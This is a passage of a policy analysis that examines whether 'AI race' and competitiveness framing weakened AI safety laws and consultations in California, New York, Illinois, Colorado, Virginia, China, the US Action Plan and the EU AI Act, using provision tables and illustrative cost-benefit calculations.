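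Anthropic, which supported SB 53, cited a race between companies as a reason for binding rules. It told legislators that the law would let developers of increasingly powerful models compete on equal terms, and that without it they might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

The decoration hypothesis fits California best of the four. Companies objected to particular duties, legislators removed or softened many of them, and the official explanation mentions the opposition, not a foreign rival. The real-competition hypothesis explains part of the result, because SB 53 mostly keeps duties that large developers say they already carry out and that presumably cost them little. It doesn't explain why contractors lost their protection or why the penalty was lowered, which saves a law-abiding company very little.

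The evidence fits the lost ground hypothesis less well. The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0, so talk of China evidently didn't deter many senators. Race framing was also more prominent nationally in 2025, after DeepSeek's success and Trump's return, yet California enacted its first frontier safety law that year. Whether SB 53 counts as lost ground depends on the baseline, because it is a large retreat from SB 1047 but a gain over having no law, which was the situation after the veto.

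The changed coverage hypothesis, that race framing favors rules about catastrophic risks, fails for this pair. SB 1047 covered such risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, but Newsom vetoed it after signing 17 other AI bills within a few weeks, many of them about more ordinary risks.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* provide detailed comparisons.

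| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Kept and extended |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Companies with the main duties | Those spending over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million in total | Those with revenue above $500 million | Probably narrowed |
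| Size of harm covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Widened for deaths and injuries |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, including contractors | No | Dropped |
| Report with each new model | No | Yes | Added |
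| Statement of ownership filed with the state | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Added |
| Oversight | Homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules and fees from large developers | Strengthened |

A single score would hide most of these changes. On the seven-item stringency checklist, the act loses two points for the audit and gains one for an enforcer with its own income, so its total falls only from 8 to 7. The checklist has no item for a ban on release, and it scores a fixed penalty of $1 million the same as one of $10 million.

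The most prominent race framing about the bill came from the super PAC Leading the Future, which claimed in November 2025 that state laws of this kind would help China win. The legislature had passed the strict version five months earlier, so the campaign could have influenced only the deal with Hochul. Two other events could also have persuaded the governor. California had enacted SB 53 in September, which provided a model from another large state, and Trump signed the order threatening state AI laws on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the act.

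California's SB 53 appears to have been the strongest influence on the text of New York's law. Cooley found that New York copied its framework requirements from SB 53, along with the definition of a frontier model, almost word for word. New York also dropped its audit requirement and its ban on release, neither of which is in California's law. The usual argument for such copying is that differing state laws create a patchwork, which doesn't depend on rivalry with China.

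New York's officials kept the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days, set higher penalties for repeat violations, and gave a regulator power to add reporting duties. They would probably have chosen the lighter rule in each case if they had feared for the state's place in a race. The exception is the whistleblower section, which New York dropped although California has one. Neither copying nor the cost of compliance explains that omission well. Officials may have thought that New York's general employment law was enough, as trade groups had argued about California's.

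The decoration hypothesis again looks better than the lost ground hypothesis, though with less support than in California, where an official document gives the reason for the cuts. New York also adopted much of the compromise in California's SB 53. If lobbying or race framing weakened that bill, much of the effect carried over to New York without anyone having to repeat the argument in Albany.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

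Illinois adopted a stricter version of the same law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It closely follows SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Legislators in both of those states had removed the same requirement.

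The national rhetoric had not softened. By July, the White House had issued its order against state laws, opposed Utah's bill and urged Congress to override the states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois House still passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly so. Race framing and federal pressure together therefore don't always prevent a new duty. They might still have made the bill milder, but there is no stricter Illinois draft to compare it with.

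Auditors check whether a company has kept to its own published safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with modest promises could therefore pass easily. The duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, so Congress could override them before they apply.

Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that both parties and some of the industry backed the act. This counts against the view that party decides everything, and it fits the decoration hypothesis, in which duties survive when companies don't fight them. The new duty concerns catastrophic risks, which also gives some support to the changed coverage hypothesis. Illinois legislators may also have worried less about the industry's reaction, because a state with few frontier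 developers has little to lose if they dislike its laws and can still regulate their products.

### Colorado and Virginia on discrimination

While some states regulate the largest models, Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Its main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and the state replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026.

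| Provision | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to people affected by a decision | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review of a decision | Yes, on appeal where feasible | Yes | Kept, and now central |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Risk management programs | Yes | No | Dropped |

Colorado removed the duty to carry out impact assessments, which make a company look for bias across everyone the system affects before anyone complains. The new law keeps human review, which starts when one person objects to one decision. A woman whose job application fails can ask someone to look at it again, but she can't see whether the software rejects women more often than men. The new law may help more individuals get a hearing, but it makes a pattern of discrimination harder to discover.

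Colorado faced unusually strong legal pressure. The December 2025 order had singled out its law, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case. A legislature under that pressure has good reason to remove the duties under attack, whatever its views on China. The administration cited the AI race to justify its wider campaign, but its specific complaint about Colorado was that the state's anti-discrimination duties distorted what AI systems produce.

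Doubts about the law also long predated the lawsuit. Polis warned that it was complex when he signed it, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. If legislators would have cut the impact assessments anyway, the litigation affected the timing more than the content. Real competition may explain part of the change, since assessments cost money and the state kept cheaper duties, though most of the companies involved, such as employers, landlords and lenders, aren't competing with Chinese firms for customers in Colorado.

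Virginia's bill has no second version to compare because Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. A Democratic legislature had passed the bill, House Bill 2094. Like Colorado's law, it would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions to guard against discrimination. Youngkin objected that it would especially burden small firms and start-ups, and would cost Virginia jobs and investment. His objection used competitiveness language about the state's economy, not about competition with China.

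Polis and Youngkin had similar worries about similar bills, but Polis signed and Youngkin vetoed. Party is the obvious explanation, although Colorado's later retreat shows that a Democratic state could reach a similar outcome. Competitiveness language appeared in both cases, so it can't explain the different decisions.

Compared with the laws on frontier models, the discrimination laws fit the changed coverage hypothesis. Colorado removed its assessments in the same month that Illinois legislators voted for audits of catastrophic risk. Virginia enacted no discrimination law, while California and New York kept at least a reporting system for weapons and cyberattacks. But there are simpler explanations. Frontier laws affect a few rich companies that already write safety plans, while a law about hiring and lending affects thousands of ordinary businesses, many of which can complain to a local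 legislator.

### China's draft and final rules

China, on the other side of the supposed race, published draft rules for generative AI services in 2023 and issued the final version, the Interim Measures, on July 10 of that year. Abiri identifies two substantive relaxations from the draft to the final version.

| Provision | Draft, 2023 | Final, July 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessments | Yes | Yes | Kept |
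| Filing of algorithms with the state | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Content must follow "core socialist values" | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| General licensing before release | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Requirement that output be true and accurate | Yes | No | Dropped |

Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous" and reported that Beijing wanted to support the development of generative AI. Abiri treats the change as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice and cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

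Chinese leaders used race framing more than four years before the draft. In October 2018, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. If the framing was already present when officials wrote the strict version, it can't by itself explain why they relaxed it within months. Something else must have changed, such as comments from companies or new worries about the economy. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts.

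No developer of a language model could have guaranteed accurate output in 2023, so officials with no interest in a race would probably have dropped the accuracy requirement too. The relaxation of the licensing rule is better evidence for the lost ground and real competition hypotheses, because approval before release takes time and Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The surviving duties protect the state's control over information, which a government could easily regard as a matter of security. That fits the changed coverage hypothesis, but the Communist Party would probably have kept its content controls anyway.

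### What a few pairs can and can't prove

In all four pairs, the later text has weaker duties overall, and someone had been talking about a race or competitiveness. This is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks, because strict proposals usually lose duties on the way to becoming law. Leahey found that only about a third of proposed federal obligations survive in recognizable form, and that finding covered rules of every kind, most of them unrelated to China.

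If four out of four bills weakened after race framing, that would be some evidence that the framing contributed, but not enough to settle the question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of strict technology bills lose important duties even when nobody mentions a race, and that race framing raises the share to 90%. The chance that four independent bills would all weaken is 0.7⁴, or 24%, if framing has no effect, and 0.9⁴, or 66%, if it has this fairly large effect. The result is therefore less than three times as likely with the effect as without it.

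Even this overstates the evidence, because the cases aren't independent. New York copied California, so the two are closer to one observation than two. Illinois used the same template, and Wilson Sonsini describes another law built on it, with identical thresholds for computing and revenue. The cases are also famous partly because the laws changed so much. A researcher who picks famous cases will therefore find weakening in nearly all of them, whatever caused it, and the odds in the calculation fall to about even.

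The comparison also has too few cases to separate the possible causes. Race framing, heavy lobbying, party control and legal threats can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and the four pairs and two single laws cover at most six. The most useful case would be a strict bill that faced heavy lobbying but no race framing, but the set doesn't include one. By 2024 almost every important AI bill in the United States had an opponent who mentioned China.

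Tracing one duty at a time is more promising than adding more cases like these. SB 53's audit requirement is a good candidate because legislators removed it within a few weeks in the summer of 2025. A researcher could collect every dated draft and letter from that period and interview the staff who negotiated the amendments. Evidence that companies asked for the cut because of cost, and that nobody mentioned China, would strongly support the decoration hypothesis. If a legislator who had resisted the same request in June accepted it in August, citing DeepSeek, the lost ground hypothesis would have its first well-documented case.

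## What consultations asked for and what governments kept

When officials consult on a plan or rule, companies and citizens put their requests in writing. Researchers need these dated records of who asked for what to trace individual duties. They can check whether a company mentioned China when it asked for lighter duties, and whether the final document granted the request. It is harder to show that the government granted it because the company asked.

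The largest AI case is the consultation on the US AI Action Plan. Officials invited comments on February 6, 2025 and published 10,068 of them in April. They had already set the plan's goal, which according to NITRD, the federal office that hosts the responses, was to define the policies needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. Because the question already used race and competitiveness language, a company that answered in the same terms may have been trying to persuade the government, or just repeating its words to please it.

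### Who answered and what they wanted

About 93% of the comments came from individuals, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Around 95% of the individuals wrote about copyright, many worried about artists, and over 90% sent very short, negative comments with little policy detail. The White House (2025) announced that the huge volume of comments "reflects the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". That was true, but the opening of the announcement omitted that most of the commenters were objecting.

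IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organizations. It tagged 1,129 as concerning infrastructure and 605, about one in eight, as concerning evidence of AI's risks. The 605 include proposals for required testing, outside audits and incident reporting, which would be risk provisions if the government made them binding. Companies developing the most advanced models tended to concentrate on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of AI's risks.

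*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished plan, using topic modeling and word frequencies to find the main subjects in the plan and in the comments from individuals, academics, companies and other groups. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while the other groups were more concerned with how to develop it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

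This is good evidence of whose subjects the plan covers, but weaker evidence of whose side the government took. A company asking Congress to override state safety laws and a campaign group asking Congress to leave them in place would use many of the same words, so a topic model could group their comments together. The comparison also favors companies because officials had asked how to keep America dominant in AI. A plan that answered that question would resemble the comments that answered it, even if nobody in the White House had read them.

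### Labels that combine race framing with deregulation

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to identify the positions submissions took as well as the subjects they covered. They read 45 submissions closely and had a language model classify all 10,068 by type of organization and "worldview". Each submission could receive two of six worldviews: Accelerationist, Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator, Safety Advocate, Public Interest AI and National Security Hawk.

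The researchers first compared two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed about 99% of the time on the type of organization and about 85% of the time on worldview. High agreement on organization type was likely even by chance, because 97% of the comments that the study kept ended up in a single group. If both models used the groups in roughly the final proportions, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.81, which is still good. The agreement on worldview matters more here, but it shows only that the models tended to make the same choice, which could be wrong.

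Carvão and colleagues chose Gemini because it was cheaper, added rules for ambiguous cases to the prompt, and corrected a few errors by hand. They also had Gemini discard 485 comments as off-topic, unserious or too vague, including a request for data centers in Utah and a comment that AI "has no place in the future of America". The second comment does take a position on policy, and discarding comments like it makes the public look slightly less hostile to AI than it was.

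The final groups were 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group included universities, campaigners and individuals, among them thousands of worried artists, but also trade associations, banks, PepsiCo and the US Chamber of Commerce. A chart comparing industry with civil society therefore counts some business comments as civil society.

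The close reading is more informative about differences between organizations:

- **Large technology companies** all wanted American leadership but disagreed about rules. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed. Microsoft and IBM talked more about trust, though IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits.
- **Venture capital firms** were the most opposed to regulation. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".
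- **Smaller technology companies** varied. Workday and ServiceNow supported voluntary standards, while Cloudflare wanted open-source models to move freely across borders.
- **Civil rights and digital rights groups** wanted enforceable duties. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for bias audits and impact assessments with legal force.

The full set of labels can't be used to test whether commenters who talk about China also want weaker rules. The prompt defines an Accelerationist as someone who emphasizes "speed, innovation, deregulation, and competitiveness", and lists both "cut red tape" and "compete with China" as typical phrases. A comment can get the label for either idea, so any link between the two in the labels would mostly reflect the definition.

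Another instruction makes the problem worse. The model had to classify comments about a global AI race as National Security Hawk rather than Responsible AI, even if they mentioned risk governance or accountability, unless they clearly focused on fairness or ethics. Suppose that 200 commenters divide evenly into four groups of 50, according to whether they mention the race and whether they want more or fewer safety duties. Under a strict reading of the prompt, the 100 who want fewer duties become Accelerationists, and half of them mention the race. Of the 100 who want more duties, the 50 who mention the race become National Security Hawks and the other 50 become Responsible AI Advocates. Race framing then appears in 50% of Accelerationist comments and 0% of Responsible AI comments, although it was unrelated to support for deregulation in the original data.

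Carvão and colleagues wanted to map broad outlooks, and such labels are reasonable for that. As with bills, a test would need separate labels for framing and for duties. One comment can contain both, so IFP's database would be a good place to start because it already separates the recommendations. A person spending two minutes on each recommendation could label all 4,784 in about 160 hours.

### How companies used China in their submissions

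Until someone does that work, reading individual submissions is the best way to see what submitters use the argument about China for. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission by quoting Trump's order on American dominance, then made five groups of requests.

| Request | Connection to China | Does the request depend on China? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state laws on the security of advanced models | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | No. Differing state laws are costly whoever the competitors are |
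| Export rules that spread American AI abroad | China and its allies would be in a tier of countries with no access | Mostly |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same data anyway | Partly. OpenAI also argues that American law already allows it |
| Faster construction of data centers and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party | No. Slow permits delay construction anyway |
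| Faster government purchasing of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in government | No. OpenAI says federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three in business |

At least three of the five requests would make sense even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI also wrote that its proposals derived from, or updated, an economic blueprint it had already published. Both points favor the decoration hypothesis, in which companies add language about the race with China to requests they would make anyway. But the argument about enforcement has merit, because a state can't easily fine the developer of a Chinese model that anyone can download.

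The first request would most directly remove risk provisions. Companies that joined OpenAI's proposed federal partnership would be exempt from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI's example of such rules was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. In return for the exemption, the government would learn about the companies' models and could test them. The partnership would therefore replace enforceable state duties with cooperation that a company could end.

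Anthropic (2025) used similar language to ask for more oversight. It wanted the government to test powerful models, keep the AI Safety Institute and tighten controls on chip exports. It also said the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence of them.

Both companies cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI presented it as a sign that America's lead was narrow, and argued for relief from state laws. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious, and argued that the government should be able to test such models quickly. OpenAI also mentioned that R1 would give harmful instructions, but used this to argue for distrusting Chinese AI rather than for testing American AI.

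Other groups besides Anthropic also used competitive language. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, wanted to "deny advantages to adversaries" and build trust in American AI (*Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, 2025). IFP's comment combined American leadership with research on AI reliability and government evaluation of models. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, mostly used milder language about keeping the country "competitive in the global economy". Just Security, a legal and policy site, compared the major submissions and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them, whatever rules they called for.

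The submissions give some support to the changed coverage hypothesis. Anthropic requested oversight concerning biological weapons, cyberattacks and model theft, while companies rarely mentioned discrimination, according to Carvão and colleagues. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to make these requests. It already ran tests of the kind it requested, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that didn't.

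### What the Action Plan kept

*AI in every home*, published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, gives the fullest comparison of the finished plan with what about 755 organizations requested in their comments. The table combines the paper's findings with the company submissions and Anthropic's response to the plan.

| Request | Who made it | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| More energy and faster permits for data centers | OpenAI, Anthropic and many other organizations | Yes, with deeper cuts to environmental rules than commenters had suggested |
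| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms | Partly, through limits on some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules |
| Government testing of models for security risks | Anthropic; OpenAI on a voluntary basis | Yes |
| Stronger export controls | Anthropic and others | Yes, although the administration had recently decided to allow sales of one advanced chip to China |
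| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organizations, including some that wanted faster development | No |
| A federal privacy law | Many organizations | No |
| Rules on copyright and AI training | Numerous organizations and nearly all of the individuals | No |

The plan omits safeguards for high-risk uses, although they were among the organizations' most common priorities. This is partly because the plan is advisory and couldn't have imposed a duty on anyone, but it could still have recommended one, as it recommended many other things. The plan supports security testing, but that isn't a risk provision unless a law requires companies to take part.

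Security testing stayed but safeguards for people affected by AI decisions did not, as the changed coverage hypothesis predicts. The plan also tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks. Few organizations had made opposition to "woke AI" a priority in their comments. This instruction probably came from the administration's own partisan politics more than from competition with China.

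Copyright counts against the idea that race framing usually works. OpenAI used its strongest language in its copyright request, warning that if only Chinese developers had free access to data, "the race for AI is effectively over". The plan does not mention copyright. Trump did support a flexible reading of the law in a speech announcing the plan, so OpenAI may have won some sympathy. The thousands of people who wanted more protection for artists got neither sympathy nor a policy.

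In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan and wrote that many of its recommendations "reflect" the company's own submission, though it wanted more on public reporting of safety tests. It also described one recommendation, on obstacles to federal use of AI, in nearly the same words as its own earlier request. A company has good reasons to tell its customers and investors that the White House listened to it, so a researcher looking for copied text should compare the submission with the plan itself, not with the company's summary.

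### Similarity and influence

A policy may match a company's comment for at least three reasons other than persuasion. The government may have decided first, the company and the government may have responded to the same event, such as the release of R1, or they may have settled the matter in private. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the administration "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations about AI strategy, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. If so, the written submission may only summarize what officials had already heard.

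Excluding requests for things the government had announced before the consultation would make the comparison fairer. In an invented example, companies make 100 requests and the final plan includes 60, while campaign groups make 100 and the plan includes 25, so companies seem more than twice as successful. But officials had already announced 50 of the companies' requests, of which 45 reached the plan, and 10 of the campaigners' requests, of which nine did. Among the new requests, companies succeeded with 15 out of 50, or 30%, and campaigners with 16 out of 90, or 18%. The gap falls from 35 percentage points to 12. The same problem arises in practice, because Trump had promised both dominance and fewer barriers in his January order, before anyone commented.

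Research on other federal rules also suggests caution about attributing changes to comments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 36 rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency and 70,075 comments on them, tracking individual duties such as deadlines, thresholds and reporting requirements. Most of the duties the agency revised had drawn no comments. Rulemakings with more engagement had more revision, but within a single rulemaking, neither the amount of comment on a duty nor the type of commenter was clearly related to how the duty changed. If AI rules work similarly, a safety duty could weaken between the draft and final versions even if no company commented on it.

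Officials can also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to protect a rule in court. Other studies reviewed in the paper find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so the general evidence is mixed.

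Tran and colleagues' own study comes closest to providing evidence from particular agencies and sectors. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related consultations at 10 federal agencies and counted the sources each one cited. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites.

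The real competition hypothesis predicts that officials will cut duties they can show to be costly. If companies supply few sources, officials will struggle to show this cost from the comments alone. But a company may know its own compliance costs without having a publication to cite, and Tran and colleagues did not record what each source was meant to prove. They also could not test whether the comments influenced the rules, because many of the consultations have not yet led to one.

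State consultations would be more useful for explaining state laws, but studies that match submissions to final state AI rules are hard to find. California's staff analysis of SB 53 partly makes up for this because it covers both the objections and the amendments. Federal officials published the comments on the Action Plan without a similar analysis.

### Consultations in other countries

Governments that don't talk about a race can also respond poorly to public comments. In 2024 the Biden administration's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public about the risks and benefits of AI models whose weights anyone can download. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found that the agency asked about 52 questions, that most respondents answered only one or two, and that the final report included no details about the public response. Outsiders therefore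 can't tell which arguments the agency accepted.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares this consultation with two others. For each, it examines who responded, how the government publicized the request, what background material it provided, and whether it showed how it used the answers.

| Country | Subject | Submissions | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Supporting responsible AI | 510 | Individuals, 36% of those published |
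| Colombia | Ethical and sustainable adoption of AI | 73 | Academia, 58% |
| United States | Models with open weights | 326 | Individuals, 74% |

Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, but Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments reached a broad public or responded properly to what people told them. The Australian and Colombian consultations were specifically about responsible or ethical AI. If governments neglect comments even when they ask about ethics, the neglect of individuals in the American Action Plan may have little to do with China. However, the three consultations differ in too many other ways to show how much the framing matters.

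Canada's 2025 consultation on its national AI strategy used competitiveness language, asking, among other questions, how to attract investment and scale "Canadian AI champions". It received about 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants. Officials used language models, with human review, to sort and summarize the responses. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of the entries contained words about economic benefits and 34.6% contained words about harms, though an entry that called privacy worries exaggerated would still count as mentioning a harm. The official summary gave no such figures, so readers couldn't tell that the two topics came up almost equally often.

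*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) tested the official summaries on two topics, education and trust. The method converts each person's answer and each of a summary's six sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close the answer is to the nearest sentence. On education, the average closeness was 0.514 for the official summary and 0.565 when the answers of six randomly chosen participants replaced it. The result for trust was similar. The comparison slightly disadvantages the official summaries, because participants' answers probably resemble one another in style as well as content.

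Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. The study counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line however good the summary is, so these totals are weak evidence that the summaries left people out.

The summary missed some groups much more than others. On trust, it missed 88% of the group that distrusted technology companies and their oversight. On education, it missed 79% of those who criticized how schools use technology, but nobody in the group that wanted workforce skills. It missed smaller shares of the groups that asked for regulation, leaving out half of one that also wanted transparency and under 2% of another that also wanted education.

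Safe AI and public trust was one of the eight themes in Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, so *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, by the campaign group OpenMedia, exaggerates when it says the government asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. But several of the other themes concerned adoption, commercialization and growing Canadian companies, and people asked about investment will naturally write about investment. Some of the competitiveness language in the responses therefore came from the officials who wrote the questions.

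## How impact statements count competitiveness and safety

When a company tells officials that a safety duty would cost too much, its cost estimate may reappear in the regulatory impact statement for the proposed rule. The competitiveness argument then appears as a number, often without any mention of China or a race. That number is hard to counter unless someone has also quantified the harm the duty would prevent.

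### The parts of an impact statement

Governments use different templates, but a full statement usually has six parts.

| Part | What officials have to answer | How race framing or competitiveness language could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What goes wrong without the rule? | They describe the problem as regulation, not harm from AI |
| Options | What could the government do, including nothing? | They leave out strict options as unrealistic in a race |
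| Costs | Who pays, and how much? | They add lost investment to compliance costs |
| Benefits | What harm would each option prevent? | They price savings for companies but describe avoided harm only in words |
| Competitiveness test | What happens to companies' costs, innovation and position against foreign rivals? | They count cheaper compliance as a gain but ignore customers' trust |
| Preferred option | Which option is best overall? | They give growth more weight than protection |

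The figures also depend on the baseline, the officials' forecast of what would happen without the proposal. Officials count the compliance costs of a proposed safety law against it. Once the law is enacted, they can count those same costs as savings from a proposal to repeal or delay it.

In the simple model of regulatory choice, race framing led the regulator to give competitiveness more weight. An impact statement can show where officials applied that weight, but only if they did the calculation before choosing and not to justify a choice they had already made.

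### When a strict rule wins or loses

Suppose a government is considering rules for AI systems that help run power grids. A light rule would make companies publish a safety plan, and a strict one would require independent testing before release. The figures below are invented and in millions of euros a year.

| | Do nothing | Light rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | 0 | 10 | 60 |
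| Value of everyday errors prevented | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| **Net benefit, severe accidents left as text** | **0** | **5** | **−20** |
| Expected severe harm prevented | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| **Net benefit, severe accidents priced** | **0** | **15** | **30** |

If officials write only that a severe accident "could have serious consequences", the light rule ranks first and the strict rule looks worse than doing nothing. Officials can include such accidents in the calculation by multiplying the chance of an accident by the damage it would do. If an accident costing €10 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is €100 million a year. If the light rule prevents a tenth of that harm and the strict rule prevents half, the strict rule ranks first.

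The 1% is the weak point, because nobody has enough experience of such accidents to measure it. Officials can instead work out how large the expected harm, *H*, must be for the ranking to flip. The strict rule beats the light one when

−20 + 0.5*H* > 5 + 0.1*H*

which means that *H* must exceed €62.5 million. For an accident costing €10 billion, that is a yearly chance of 0.625%, or about one accident every 160 years. Ministers can then argue about whether the risk is above or below that line, even if no one can say exactly what it is. This is called break-even analysis, and US budget officials have recommended it since 2003 for benefits that are hard to price.

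A competitiveness entry can reverse the ranking again. If officials count €40 million of lost investment against the strict rule, its net benefit falls from €30 million to −€10 million. Some of that loss may be real, but if companies invest less because compliance costs them €60 million, part of the €40 million is already counted in that €60 million.

Foreign competition can also reduce the benefits of a strict rule. Suppose half the customers switch to a foreign product that the rule doesn't cover, so the strict rule prevents only €25 million of severe harm. With everything else unchanged, its net benefit falls to €5 million, which is less than the light rule's. This example illustrates the real competition hypothesis, which is sound where customers would switch. It is weaker for a law such as the EU's AI Act, which also covers foreign systems sold in the EU.

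### The EU's assessment in 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in 2021. Officials compared doing nothing with five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for particular uses, binding requirements for high-risk systems, the same requirements plus voluntary codes for other systems, and binding requirements for all AI. They chose binding requirements for high-risk systems plus voluntary codes for the others.

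Officials estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, about 4% of an assumed development cost of €170,000. The maximum for the whole economy was €100 million to €500 million a year, plus around €100 million to verify compliance. Covering all AI would have cost about €3 billion, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for verification. Officials rejected that option as disproportionate, although they thought it would protect people best.

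Officials put no money value on the injuries or discrimination that the act would prevent. Instead, they gave each option plus signs for how well it met the act's objectives, which included safety, fundamental rights, legal certainty and a single market. A voluntary label was cheap, but they judged it no better than doing nothing at protecting people. So a binding option can be chosen even when safety has no money value, if officials make safety one of the goals and don't compare only monetary costs and benefits.

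The officials discussed competitiveness at length. They wrote that compliance would make AI projects more expensive, but that greater trust could increase demand. As an example of a conflict between competitiveness and people's rights, they described software for choosing job applicants that might be profitable only if its maker didn't have to stop it discriminating against women. They wrote that the right to equal treatment should outweigh the lost business in that case.

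The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, let the proposal proceed on condition that officials acted on its recommendations. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, doubted that only about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), he complained that the act's definition was much broader and asked Parliament's own analysts for a substitute assessment. The estimated cost depends heavily on the high-risk share. If covering all AI would cost €3 billion, covering 10% would cost €300 million and covering 30% would cost €900 million.

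Cost estimates for small companies also depend heavily on the baseline. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute whose study supplied the original figures, replied that a completely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance is about €400,000, but only a company with no such system would pay the full amount, and it could reuse the system for its next product.

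### The savings behind the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules applied, the European Commission proposed amending the act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presents the changes as part of a program to strengthen European competitiveness and reduce burdens, and mentions the aim of making the EU "a global leader in AI". This is mostly competitiveness language, with a little race framing.

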